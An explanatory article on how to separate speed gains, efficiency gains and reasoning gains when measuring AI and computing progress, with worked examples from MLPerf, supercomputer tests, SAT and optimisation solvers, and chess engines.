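# Telling speed gains from reasoning gains when measuring technological and AI progress

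## What counts as a speed gain, an efficiency gain and a reasoning gain

Measures of technological progress often combine several kinds of improvement into one number. This is especially common in artificial intelligence (AI), where a new system tends to combine new chips, a new program and more computing time. For comparison, suppose a delivery firm's lorry takes four hours to carry a load between two towns. The firm can buy a lorry that drives twice as fast, or it can keep the old lorry and find a road half as long. Either way the load arrives in two hours, and a customer who knows only the delivery time cannot tell which change the firm made. The firm can also start using a ferry to deliver to an island that its lorries could not reach by any road, however fast they drove.

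The terms used from here on follow the same lines:

- A *speed gain* means the same operations done in less time, or more of them done at once, with no change to the program. This is the faster lorry, or a second lorry.
- An *efficiency gain* means the same result from fewer operations, less text or less money. This is the shorter road.
- A *reasoning gain* means results that the older system did not reach at any budget tested, where the *budget* is whatever a system may spend on a task: time, operations, text, money or actions. This is the island.
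- A *learning gain* means the same skill acquired from less data or experience, like a driver who knows the road after one trip instead of ten.

"Reasoning gain" refers only to a system's results, whatever internal process produced them. A system that got better results by recalling more facts would also qualify.

### Operations, tokens and benchmarks

Most of the recent measurements concern language models, programs that read text and produce more of it one token at a time. A *token* is roughly a short word or part of one. *Training* adjusts a model's parameters, a large set of numbers, until the model predicts text well. *Test-time compute* (also "inference compute") is the computation a trained model uses while working on a task. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a proposal for trading computation as a commodity, describes training as a one-off fixed cost and inference as a cost that recurs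 with every use. Progress can therefore make a model cheaper to train, cheaper to run, or both.

The usual unit on both sides is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a test of methods for predicting how models improve with size, uses the standard approximation that running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Training takes about 6, because it also involves working out how to adjust the parameters, which requires about twice as much arithmetic as making the prediction. Running a model with 100 billion active parameters therefore takes about 200 billion FLOP per token, whichever chip it runs on.

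A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *GIM* (2026), for example, has 820 prompts. Answering each prompt five times took about 56 million tokens per tested configuration, or nearly 14,000 tokens per answer. Testing 47 configurations took roughly $10^{21}$ FLOP in total. The largest training runs probably passed $10^{26}$ FLOP, a hundred thousand times as much, in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

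None of these counts measures time. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports training in petaflop-days and calculates the figure from a formula instead of timing the chips. A petaflop-day is the number of operations a machine does in one day at $10^{15}$ operations a second, so $10^{26}$ FLOP is about 1.2 million petaflop-days. A machine ten times as fast finishes the same number of operations in a tenth of the days.

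That makes the FLOP a natural unit for efficiency gains. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated research on language models, includes a task to cut the training FLOP per token while keeping prediction error below a fixed threshold and the pool of training data fixed at 631.2 million tokens. Faster hardware does not help on this task. However, the count leaves out parameter updates and some smaller operations such as normalization, so a method that moved work into those operations would appear to use less compute than it does.

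### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The distinction between faster and better thinking is older than language models. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours running at a much higher clock speed and "strong superhumanity" for something beyond that. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, used the same example to draw the same distinction in a draft answer to the question "What is superintelligence?", but allowed that the line might not be at all clear-cut.

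Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expanded the pair to three, and his version is now the best known. Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote his definitions in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Trazzi and Yampolskiy want to keep AI safe by limiting its hardware, but they point out that a machine held to human speed could still be superintelligent in quality.

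In *Superintelligence 5* (2014), Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, compared the forms to ways of being a better baker: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. Baking more cakes mostly falls under speed gains as defined above, since it amounts to running more copies of an unchanged program. But adding copies is a weaker sort of speed gain because, as Grace notes, the task has to split into parts, the parts have to communicate, and no single cake comes out sooner. One person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit faster than one. Bostrom's collective form can also improve through better organisation of its members, which is not a speed gain because it changes the program.

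The weak point is "quality", because defining a quality superintelligence as one that is *qualitatively* smarter is circular and gives no way to check whether a given machine qualifies. Bostrom's analogies, such as the gap between other animals and humans, don't provide a measurement. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) argues more broadly that the book shifts between three conceptions of intelligence: the ability to do most human cognitive tasks, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. On this reading, the argument for explosive self-improvement needs a single quantity that can grow, while the argument that a superintelligence would be good at designing AI needs the full range of human abilities.

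Defining a reasoning gain by results avoids circularity, but the gain is then always relative to a particular older system, set of tasks and range of budgets. The definition also provides no way to rank one new result as cleverer than another.

The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, observed that very fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody considers them intelligent. He also attributed the victory of IBM's Watson program on a general-knowledge quiz show largely to the button, because Watson had no nerves between brain and arm and so could always press first. If he is right, Watson's win was in good part a speed gain, though Wilks does not break down how many points came from pressing first.

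Bostrom and Wilks disagree most sharply over whether speed can lead to quality. Bostrom holds that any of the three forms could in time develop the technology for the others. Wilks finds this odd because the forms are supposed to be independent, and argues that the quality of AI has improved through better theories and algorithms, together with greater capacity, but never through faster processors alone. I think much of the dispute goes away once we separate what causes a gain from what kind of gain it is. A faster chip, which is a speed gain, may let a laboratory train a larger model in the same number of months. That model is a different program and may well bring a reasoning gain, which the faster chip made possible.

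### The score curve and the shift test

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes each system by a function $s(x)$, the score the system reaches with a budget of $x$. The plot of this function is the system's *capability curve*. In its 2026 review of capability metrics, METR notes that most evaluations report the score at a single budget, which gives only one point on the curve.

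Suppose a new system is just the old one made $c$ times as fast or as efficient. Spending $x$ on the new system then buys what $cx$ bought on the old one:

$$s_{\text{new}}(x) = s_{\text{old}}(cx)$$

On a logarithmic budget axis, where each step to the right multiplies the budget by ten, multiplying by $c$ means adding $\log c$, so the whole curve shifts left by $\log c$. The new system reaches every score the old one could with $1/c$ of the budget. The maximum score stays the same, so if the old system levelled off at 60%, the new one also levels off at 60%, but at a smaller budget.

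A reasoning gain raises the plateau of the curve of score against expenditure, or adds tasks that the old system never solved. If generations of models differed only by a shift of this curve to the left, with the same scores reached at lower expenditure, a single efficiency figure would describe all the progress between them. METR sees some reason to believe that new models also reach some scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any expenditure.

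The shift test on its own does not separate speed from efficiency. For that, the unit on the budget axis matters:

- With seconds on the axis, a faster chip and a leaner program both move the curve.
- With FLOP on the axis, only the leaner program does.
- With tokens on the axis, a smaller model that writes equally long answers shows no movement, even though each token costs fewer operations.
- With dollars on the axis, a price cut moves the curve even if nothing technical has changed.

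Plotting the same results against seconds and then against FLOP is the simplest way to tell a faster machine from a leaner program.

### Two systems with the same score

This invented example shows what you can't learn from a single score. An old system scores 40% with 1 minute per task, 50% with 10 minutes and 60% with 100 minutes, and running it longer doesn't raise its score any further. System A is the old system made ten times faster, and System B is a new program.

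| Minutes per task | Old system | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 65% |
| 100 | 60% | 60% | 80% |

At 1 minute, A and B both score 50%, ten points above the old system. Both also reach 50% at a tenth of the old system's cost. Anyone who tested them only at 1 minute would call them equally good.

A and B differ in the time they need to reach higher scores. The old system needed 100 minutes to reach 60%. A needs 10 minutes, again a factor of ten. B needs between 1 and 10 minutes, or about 4.6 if its score climbs evenly on the logarithmic axis, which is a factor of about 22. At 65% no factor can be calculated because the old system never reaches that score, so no value of $c$ turns the old curve into B's.

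The verdict on B depends on whether the old system had really plateaued. If the testers had stopped at 100 minutes, 60% would only be the last score they saw, and the old system might have reached 80% with more time. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the test itself can also cause an apparent plateau, for example through a timeout or a cap on the number of turns. The definition of a reasoning gain therefore refers to budgets *tested*.

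An uneven shift is weaker evidence of a reasoning gain than a higher plateau, because a pure speed gain can also shift the curve unevenly. Wilks imagines going through a phone directory with a superfast mind and hands that still turn the pages at normal speed. Software tasks can involve similar delays. Suppose a ten-minute task consists of five minutes of model computation and five minutes of waiting for a test program to finish. If the model becomes ten times faster, the task takes five and a half minutes, a speedup of about 1.8 times. A task with no waiting speeds up by the full factor of ten. Across a mixture of such tasks, the curve changes shape as it moves left, even though the model's reasoning has not improved.

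Some tasks also allow no reasoning gain. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, gives the example of noughts and crosses, which has a perfect strategy that no player can improve on by being more intelligent. Hutter argues that once two players have reached such a bound, they can differ only in speed and in the information they have to process. Similarly, a benchmark on which the old system already scores close to 100% can measure almost no reasoning gain in a new one.

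A genuine rise in the plateau can come from solving new tasks or from solving the same tasks more often. Suppose the benchmark has ten tasks and B solves eight of them every time. The old system might have solved six every time and failed the other four, or it might have solved the same eight as B on three attempts out of four, which also averages 60%. The plateau rises from 60% to 80% in both cases, but B solves new tasks only in the first. In the second, the gain is in *reliability*, which is how often a system succeeds on a task it can solve.

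McFadyen and colleagues separate the two by looking at individual tasks. They give each model five independent attempts at a task under each test condition and count the task as within *reach* only if at least two attempts succeed, which guards against a single lucky success. They then measure efficiency and reliability on the tasks within reach. Across the successive models they compared, improvement came mainly from reach and reliability, and less from efficiency (the slide to the left), which is the easiest kind of progress to express as one number.

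### Where efficiency belongs

Placing efficiency between speed and reasoning is a convention, and there are reasonable grounds for drawing the lines elsewhere. Hutter asks whether, if two programs respond identically to every input, the faster one is more intelligent. He argues that faster hardware does not necessarily mean more intelligence and observes that the same could be said of a more efficient way to compute the same function, which would put efficiency gains in the same category as speed gains.

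Others treat efficiency as central. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, which makes a learning gain the most important kind. Everyday usage leans slightly the same way, since people do call someone clever for finding a two-line proof where the textbook has two pages.

The categories also overlap. Many AI programs are *anytime algorithms*, which give better answers the longer they run. If the old system would still improve with a larger computing budget, an efficiency gain raises the score at the same budget, and that score alone can't show whether the gain came from efficiency or better reasoning. Hutter concludes that it is not trivial to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence, and some people go further and hold that all quality reduces to speed. The case for keeping efficiency separate is mostly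 practical. Counting operations can isolate it, whereas measuring elapsed time mixes it with speed and a score at a single budget mixes it with reasoning.

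## Comparing hardware while the program stays the same

Researchers can isolate a speed gain by running one program on two machines, requiring the same quality of output from both, and comparing the time, energy or money each needs. Any difference then comes from the machines. These comparisons still go wrong, mostly because people pick a measure of speed that has little to do with the job they care about.

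### Latency, throughput and peak speed

*Latency* is the time a user waits for one answer, and *throughput* is the number of answers a machine produces per hour. A second lorry doubles a delivery firm's throughput, but each load takes just as long to arrive. To produce a token, a chip running a language model has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it can share one reading among many users. Serving more users at once therefore raises the machine's throughput, but it also raises latency because each user gets text more slowly.

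Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports two results for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a system built from NVIDIA's newest AI chips. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, it produced 48,929 tokens per second in total and 31.9 per user, and one request in ten waited more than 9 seconds for its first token. With five simultaneous requests, it produced 804 tokens per second in total and 161 per user, and nine requests in ten got their first token within 0.2 seconds. On the same type of machine, total output was therefore 61 times higher with 1,536 requests than with five, but speed per user was only about a fifth as high.

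A seller can get almost any performance ratio by comparing a heavily loaded new machine with a lightly loaded old one. MLCommons (2026), the industry consortium behind these tests, therefore plots throughput against tokens per second per user at many loads. It draws the results as steps because a smooth line between two measured points could show a speed that no machine reached.

A machine's delivered performance also differs from its *peak*, the number of operations per second it could do if every arithmetic unit were busy in every clock cycle. Supercomputer operators use two standard programs to find out how much of the peak a real job gets. LINPACK solves a large system of linear equations, and its rules fix the number of operations (about $\frac{2}{3}n^3$ for $n$ equations), so a better algorithm can't raise the score. HPCG, the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient test, solves a system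 in which nearly all the coefficients are zero. The machine does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so memory speed matters more than the speed of the arithmetic units.

China's LineShine, the fastest supercomputer on both tests, has a peak of 2.736 exaflops, or $2.736 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), it delivers 80% of that on LINPACK. On HPCG it delivers 0.8%. It kept first place on both in November 2026 with unchanged scores, as Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported. The ranking lower down depends heavily on the program, as these figures from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) show:

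| Machine | LINPACK (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as share of LINPACK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |

Aurora is more than twice as fast as Fugaku on LINPACK but only just over a third as fast on HPCG. Ranking by energy efficiency changes the order again. LineShine does 52 billion LINPACK operations per second per watt, and El Capitan does 61 billion. The most efficient machine, KAIROS in Toulouse, does 73 billion, but its total speed is about one seven-hundredth of LineShine's.

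### MLPerf and AlgoPerf

MLPerf is the best-known set of hardware tests for AI. Its training tests measure the wall-clock time a system takes to train a model to a fixed quality target. One older test ended when an image classifier reached 75.9% accuracy on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Without the target, a system could look fast by stopping early with a worse model.

The tests have a closed division and an open one. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* says the closed division is for comparing hardware or software frameworks, since entrants must use the same model as the reference version. In the open division they may use a different model or retrain it, so a fast time may come from a better program. AMD entered its result for a text-to-video model in the open division, and The Decoder pointed out that this limits comparison with closed entries.

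Training times also vary from run to run. MLCommons repeats each test, discards the fastest and slowest results and averages the rest. This still leaves an uncertainty of roughly 2.5% for image tests and 5% for the others. If a run reaches the target in fewer passes through the data than the reference does with the same settings, MLCommons adjusts its time so that luck isn't mistaken for faster hardware.

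In the newest round, from November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) reports that its Vera Rubin chips were 1.4 to 2 times as fast, chip for chip, as the previous generation, the GB300. The largest gain was on DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, where 1,024 of the new chips took 4.14 minutes instead of 8.03. That run used about 71 chip-hours, whereas DeepSeek used about 2.8 million on older chips to train the original model, so the test covers a tiny part of a real training run.

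Adding chips also shortens training time, even if no chip gets faster. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that going from 256 to 1,024 chips cut the DeepSeek-V3 training time from 16 minutes to about four, with 97% scaling efficiency. The larger run therefore used about 3% more chip-hours in total.

For trained models, MLPerf has an offline test, where the machine gets all the questions at once, and a server test, where questions keep arriving and the machine must answer within a time limit. According to StorageReview, a system of 288 GB300-generation chips produced 2.49 million tokens per second offline and 1.56 million in the server test. Meeting the time limit reduced its throughput by 38%.

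A newer test called MLPerf Endpoints produced a much larger gap between the two chip generations. Koparkar compares them on Kimi K3, a large open model, at a minimum of 50 tokens per second per user. The new system delivered about 410 tokens per second per kilowatt and the old one about 37, a factor of 11, though the new system's result is provisional. Measured per chip, as in the training figures, the factor is about 28, because the new system draws about two and a half times as much power per chip. Training sped up by a factor of at most 2, but the most likely reason for the larger gap here is the minimum speed, which the old system met while serving 48 requests at once and the new one while serving 1,024. The ratio would probably shrink with a lower minimum. The old system was also measured at 56 tokens per second, so the comparison leaves out any extra users it could have served at exactly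 50.

Even the closed division doesn't fully isolate the chip. It fixes the model, but entrants can rewrite the code that runs it. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* says that software alone raised the throughput of the GB300 system by up to 2.7 times in one round. For the next round, in September 2026, HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reported a further gain of up to 1.6 times from NVIDIA's software, while the new chips were 95% faster than the GB300. A few months of software work can therefore increase speed as much as a new generation of chips. Anyone comparing two chips should run the old one with its newest software, so that software gains aren't counted as gains from the new chip.

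AlgoPerf, also run by MLCommons, instead fixes the hardware, the models and the target results, and entrants change only the training algorithm. It still measures time, but because everyone uses the same machine, a shorter time comes from a better program. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that the first competition drew 18 submissions from 10 teams. In one track, entrants could try a handful of settings and keep the best result. A method called Distributed Shampoo won this track, training about 28% faster than the baseline. In the other track, time spent on tuning counted as training time, and Schedule-Free AdamW won.

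To score an entry across many tasks, MLCommons asks what fraction of them it finishes within $\tau$ times the fastest entry's time:

$$\rho(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } t \le \tau\, t_{\text{fastest}}}{\text{number of tasks}}$$

The score is the area under this curve as $\tau$ increases. An algorithm scores well if it is never far behind the fastest, but its score depends on the other entrants. A very fast newcomer can lower everyone else's score without any of their algorithms getting slower, so AlgoPerf scores are a poor measure of progress over time. Raw training times are a better measure.

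### Speculative decoding and fast modes

Speculative decoding shortens the wait for a language model's answer without changing which answers the model tends to give. A chip serving only a few users spends most of its time reading parameters from memory while its arithmetic units sit idle, so the model can check five proposed tokens in hardly more time than it takes to produce one.

A small, fast model first drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all together. Suppose the small model gives token $x$ probability $q(x)$ and the large one gives it $p(x)$. The procedure accepts a drafted token with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$. After a rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(0, p(x) - q(x))$. Accepted drafts produce token $x$ with probability $\min(p(x), q(x))$, and replacements add the remaining $p(x) - \min(p(x),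 q(x))$. The total is $p(x)$, the same probability as if the large model had written the token alone.

If each drafted token has an independent chance $\alpha$ of acceptance and the draft is $k$ tokens long, one pass of the large model yields on average

$$\frac{1 - \alpha^{k+1}}{1 - \alpha}$$

tokens. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $k = 4$ that is about 3.4. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, who introduced the method at Google in 2022, measured speed-ups of 2.3 to 3.4 times on translation and summarisation.

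This is nearly a pure speed gain, but it takes more FLOP per token. In the example, the large model processes five positions to get 3.4 tokens, so it does about one and a half times as many operations per token, and the small model's work adds to that. The method also helps less on a crowded machine, where other users' requests already keep the arithmetic units busy.

"Fast modes" are a commercial version of the same trade. In February 2026 Anthropic began offering one for Claude Opus 4.6, with up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from the same model. It charged $150 per million output tokens, six times the standard $25. The model's capability curve therefore shifts left by a factor of up to 2.5 when plotted against seconds, but right by a factor of six when plotted against dollars. Speed may cost so much because it reduces total output. In the Vera Rubin figures, a fivefold gain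 in speed per user came with a 61-fold fall in total output.

Some products marketed for their speed also change the program. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which OpenAI released in the same month, wrote more than 1,000 tokens per second, but it was a smaller model than GPT-5.3-Codex. Its speed came partly from its smaller size, so a buyer would have to test its quality separately.

### Lower-precision arithmetic

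Scientific programs usually store each number in 64 bits, while AI chips can work with 16, 8 or even 4. A 4-bit format has only 16 possible values, so the program has to round the model's parameters coarsely, but the chip can fetch eight times as many of them per second as with 32 bits. One operation counts as one FLOP at any precision, so a FLOP rate is meaningless unless the precision is stated. On a mixed-precision version of LINPACK, El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflops, 9.2 times its standard score. LineShine reaches only 3.6 times its standard score and drops to fourth place.

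The mixed-precision test still ends with an accurate solution because the machine refines the result after doing most of the calculation in low precision. A language model generates an answer without this correction step, so rounding can change the answer.

The fixed target in MLPerf's training tests gives some protection against lost accuracy, because a run that learns worse from rounded numbers takes longer to reach the target. But a speed-up in these tests can still include a change of precision. NVIDIA credits one large improvement to a combination of a new chip, its 4-bit NVFP4 format and better software. For trained models, MLCommons sets a minimum accuracy, often 99% of the 32-bit version's score. With a 99% minimum, a model that scores 80% in 32-bit precision can drop to 79.2% and still pass.

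Companies that sell access to open models have no such floor. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 of these services with copies of the same models that it ran itself, and 24 scored significantly lower. If all the services were as accurate as the copies, a test at the usual 95% level would flag perhaps three to five by chance, so most of these losses are probably real. Lower precision is one possible cause, but some providers also cap answer length, write custom code or ship bugs.

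Checking a particular service means asking it and a full-precision copy the same questions many times. On one long-document test, Artificial Analysis raised the number of repeats per question from 10 to 25 and corrected some answer keys, and the average uncertainty fell from ±4.7 points to ±2.6. The combined index still has an uncertainty of 4.3 points, so a loss of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. To find out whether precision caused a loss, a tester has to change only the precision.

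### Computing costs since the nineteenth century

Economists have long faced a version of this problem. If this year's computer costs as much as last year's but runs twice as fast, its price has in some sense fallen, and they have to work out by how much.

William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared the cost and speed of standard calculations from manual arithmetic onwards. He found that performance had improved 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion times, depending on the standard, with a sharp acceleration around the Second World War. This is about as large a gain in the speed and cost of calculation as anyone has measured, and none of it is a reasoning gain, because a clerk and a microchip get the same sum when they add two numbers. The 45-fold gap between his two figures calls for caution. No single program ran on all of these machines, so he had to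 link different measures of performance across the decades.

Statistical agencies deal with shorter periods. The simplest method, a matched-model index, follows the price of the same computer from one year to the next, but it misses improvements that arrive with new models. A *hedonic* index estimates what buyers pay for each feature:

$$\ln(\text{price}) = a_t + b_1 \ln(\text{speed}) + b_2 \ln(\text{memory})$$

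The change in $a_t$ from year to year is the change in price with quality held constant. Suppose $b_1 = 0.8$ and a new $2,000 computer is twice as fast as last year's. At last year's prices it would have cost $2{,}000 \times 2^{0.8}$, or about $3,480, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 43%.

The result depends on which features go into the equation. An index built on clock rate and memory size can fail to reflect a machine's actual performance, as peak speed can for supercomputers. Using measured performance, Nordhaus found markedly larger price falls than the official statistics showed. Nexithon Technologies describes a similar index for AI chips, from the research group Epoch AI, that rates each chip by how many GB300s it is worth at running models. The falling price of a fixed benchmark score is a broader measure because it reflects both cheaper hardware and better programs.

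Price indexes are also hard to calculate when a new kind of product appears, because it has no price from the year before. In 1940 the economist John Hicks suggested using the price at which demand would have fallen to zero, but that price has to be guessed because the product wasn't on sale. Reasoning gains cause the same problem for speed-up factors, because a task that earlier systems couldn't do has no earlier completion time to compare with.

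### Neurons and processors

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with a modern processor, which runs at about 2 billion cycles a second (2 GHz). People often cite this ten-million-fold difference as a reason to expect machines to outthink us.

Clock rate is a poor guide to speed even between two computers. LineShine's processors run at 1.55 GHz and Fugaku's at 2.2 GHz, yet LineShine is five times as fast on LINPACK. It has nearly twice as many cores, and each core completes about 103 operations per clock cycle, compared with 26 for Fugaku's.

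Neurons differ from processors far more than these two machines differ from each other. A neuron combines signals from thousands of others before it fires, and the brain has about 86 billion neurons working in parallel, with roughly $10^{14}$ connections. Multiplying the connections by 200 Hz gives $2 \times 10^{16}$ signals per second, about a hundredth of LineShine's LINPACK score. The clock rates suggested a ratio of one to ten million. The new estimate is also uncertain, because most neurons fire far less often than 200 times a second and nobody knows how many FLOP one signal is equivalent to.

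Even with a better count, the argument would fail, because a speed comparison needs the same program running on both machines, and brains and computers share no program. People recognise a familiar object in about half a second, which leaves time for only about a hundred neural steps in a row. The brain evidently does this by running a great many steps in parallel and few in sequence, unlike most programs that run on a processor. If someone could copy a brain's program exactly onto faster hardware, the ratio of their speeds would be meaningful, but the gain would be only in speed, because the copy would have the same thoughts sooner.

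The history of AI also suggests that its progress has not come mainly from faster clock speeds. Desktop processors reached 2 GHz in 2001, ten million times the rate at which neurons fire, but no computer could hold a sensible conversation then. That ratio has barely changed since.

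## Running old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones

MLPerf can hold the program fixed because its rules require it. Outside such tests, programs and machines usually improve together. In 2008 the top chess program rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list jumped about four years ahead of its trend. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the association had moved some programs to a much faster computer around the time it added a strong new program, Rybka 3. The ratings alone can't show how much each change contributed.

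Separating speed gains from reasoning gains requires running the old program on the new machine and the new program on the old one. These results complete a two-by-two table that already has results for the old program on the old machine and the new program on the new one.

### The four-cell test

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran both old and new SAT solvers on both old and new machines. These programs determine whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Engineers use them to check chips and software, among other things.

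The researchers took three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. They ran each one on a Pentium III computer from 1999 and on a Xeon machine from 2019, with a limit of 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. On average, the solvers solved these shares of the problems:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old solvers | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| New solvers | 46.8% | 95.5% |

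The total gain is 69.2 points. Replacing the computer first adds 13.7 points and the new solvers then add 55.5, so hardware accounts for 20% of the gain. Installing the new solvers first adds 20.5 points and the new computer then adds 48.7, so hardware accounts for 70%. Both calculations are correct. They differ because each change adds more once the other has been made. The gains from making each change alone sum to only 34.2 points, and the remaining 35.0 go to whichever change comes second.

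The usual solution is to average over both orders:

$$\text{software} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(46.8 - 26.3) + (95.5 - 40.0)\right] = 38.0$$

$$\text{hardware} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(40.0 - 26.3) + (95.5 - 46.8)\right] = 31.2$$

The two parts add up to 69.2, and software's share is 55%. With three or more causes, the same method averages over every possible order, and economists call the result the Shapley value. But splitting the shared 35 points equally is only a convention. A laboratory deciding whether to buy a new computer should use the figure for the solvers it has, which is 13.7 points with the old ones or 48.7 with the new.

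If the speedups from the new machine and the new program multiply, the order in which they are introduced doesn't matter. A machine 20 times as fast and a program 50 times as fast give a factor of 1,000 in either order, and on a logarithmic scale their contributions add up exactly to the total. Checking that the speedups multiply requires measuring all four combinations of old and new machines and programs.

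Part of the shared gain in SAT probably comes from programmers fitting their solvers to current machines. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved the most problems on the new computer (195) but only 77 on the old one. The other two new solvers solved 98 and 106 on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation but suspected, among other things, that MapleSat19 was heavily tuned for modern hardware.

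Tuning can't be the full explanation, because they also tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written without hardware tricks. Knuth's version of the standard method of the early 1990s solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one. His version of its successor, which records the cause of each dead end to avoid repeating it, solved 31 on the old computer and 98 on the new one. The older method did benefit from the new computer once a separate program had simplified the formulas, and its score rose from 4 to 45.

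Fichte and colleagues presented their experiment as a contest between new solvers on the old computer and old solvers on the new one. The new solvers did better on average, but each team's three solvers together solved 124 problems. The researchers saw a slight advantage for software but no clear winner. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, a 2023 article by the same three researchers and Daniel Le Berre, cites the experiment as showing that algorithmic progress "dominates", although a tie or a 55% share is weak support for that claim.

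The choice of problems also affects the result. Fichte and colleagues rejected one collection because modern solvers found nearly all of it easy, and they avoided recent competition problems because many were too large for the old computer. A harder set might have shown a larger interaction, since the new solvers had little room to improve at 95.5%.

### Mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020

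A linear program is the problem of finding the best value of some quantity, such as the lowest delivery cost, subject to linear constraints. A mixed-integer program also requires some of the variables, such as the number of lorries sent, to be whole numbers. This makes it much harder to solve, because the solver may have to split the problem repeatedly into smaller ones, called nodes.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compares the best commercial solvers from the start and end of that period, using the fastest of each generation on each problem. Both generations ran on the same modern desktop computer to isolate the effect of software. The new solvers were about 9 times as fast on linear programs and 50 times as fast on mixed-integer ones.

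To isolate the effect of hardware, they timed one unchanged program on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the modern machine. In slides on the study, Koch and colleagues give average times of 1,146 seconds and 56 seconds, a speedup factor of about 20. The factor ranged from 16 to 39 across the 16 test problems, and its average roughly halved when other work kept the modern machine fully busy.

Multiplying the hardware and software factors gives total speed-ups of about 180 for linear programs and 1,000 for mixed-integer ones. On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for 42% of the first improvement and 57% of the second. However, the new solvers would not run on the old computer, so that combination was not measured, and the multiplication assumes that the new solvers would also have gained a factor of 20 from hardware.

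There is some reason to doubt this for mixed-integer programs. Newer solvers are faster largely because they split problems into fewer subproblems, called nodes. Of 339 problems, the old solvers finished two without any splitting and the new ones finished 25. Newer computers mostly add processor cores, which speed up solving by working on many nodes at once, so they help less when there are few nodes. Each kind of progress therefore partly reduces the benefit of the other, whereas in SAT they reinforced each other.

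The factor of 50 also covers only the 105 mixed-integer problems that both generations solved within a day. In the newest collection, the old solvers failed on 149 of 240 problems, even with 24 hours on the modern computer. The new solvers typically needed 104 seconds for these, which counts as a reasoning gain. The old solvers might have solved some of them eventually, but extra time helped little, since only 14 problems took them between two and 24 hours. On linear programs the gain was mostly in efficiency, because the old solvers could solve nearly all the same problems given enough time and memory.

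Koch and colleagues recommend reporting the speed-up on shared problems separately from the number of newly solvable ones. They show that merging the two results, by counting each failure as if it had taken the full time limit, can produce almost any number. With a one-hour limit, the new solvers come out 37 times as fast. With a 24-hour limit the factor is 335, and if each failure counts as 100 times the limit it is 8,125.

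More recent estimates are at least as large. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined speed-up for mixed-integer solvers since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude. Solvers have also begun to use graphics processors, which no leading solver did in 2020. In tests from *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025), one such method took 3.2 seconds on a problem that took the commercial solver Gurobi 1,862 seconds, but it took 12,935 seconds on another that Gurobi solved in 413. No computer from 2001 could run these methods as written, so anyone who repeats the study with them will again have an empty cell for the new solvers on the old machine.

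### Chess engines on slower and faster computers

Chess has better records than almost any other field because engines, as chess programs are called, have ratings on the Elo scale. A player rated $x$ points above an opponent should on average score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-x/400}}$$

of the available points, which is about 76% for a lead of 200.

Silver (2014) describes a match meant to test the view that chess engines had improved only because computers had. Komodo 8, a new engine, ran on a smartphone, while a leading engine from 2006 ran on a desktop computer 50 times as fast. Regan reports in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that Komodo won easily. Eight years of software improvements had therefore more than made up for the slower hardware.

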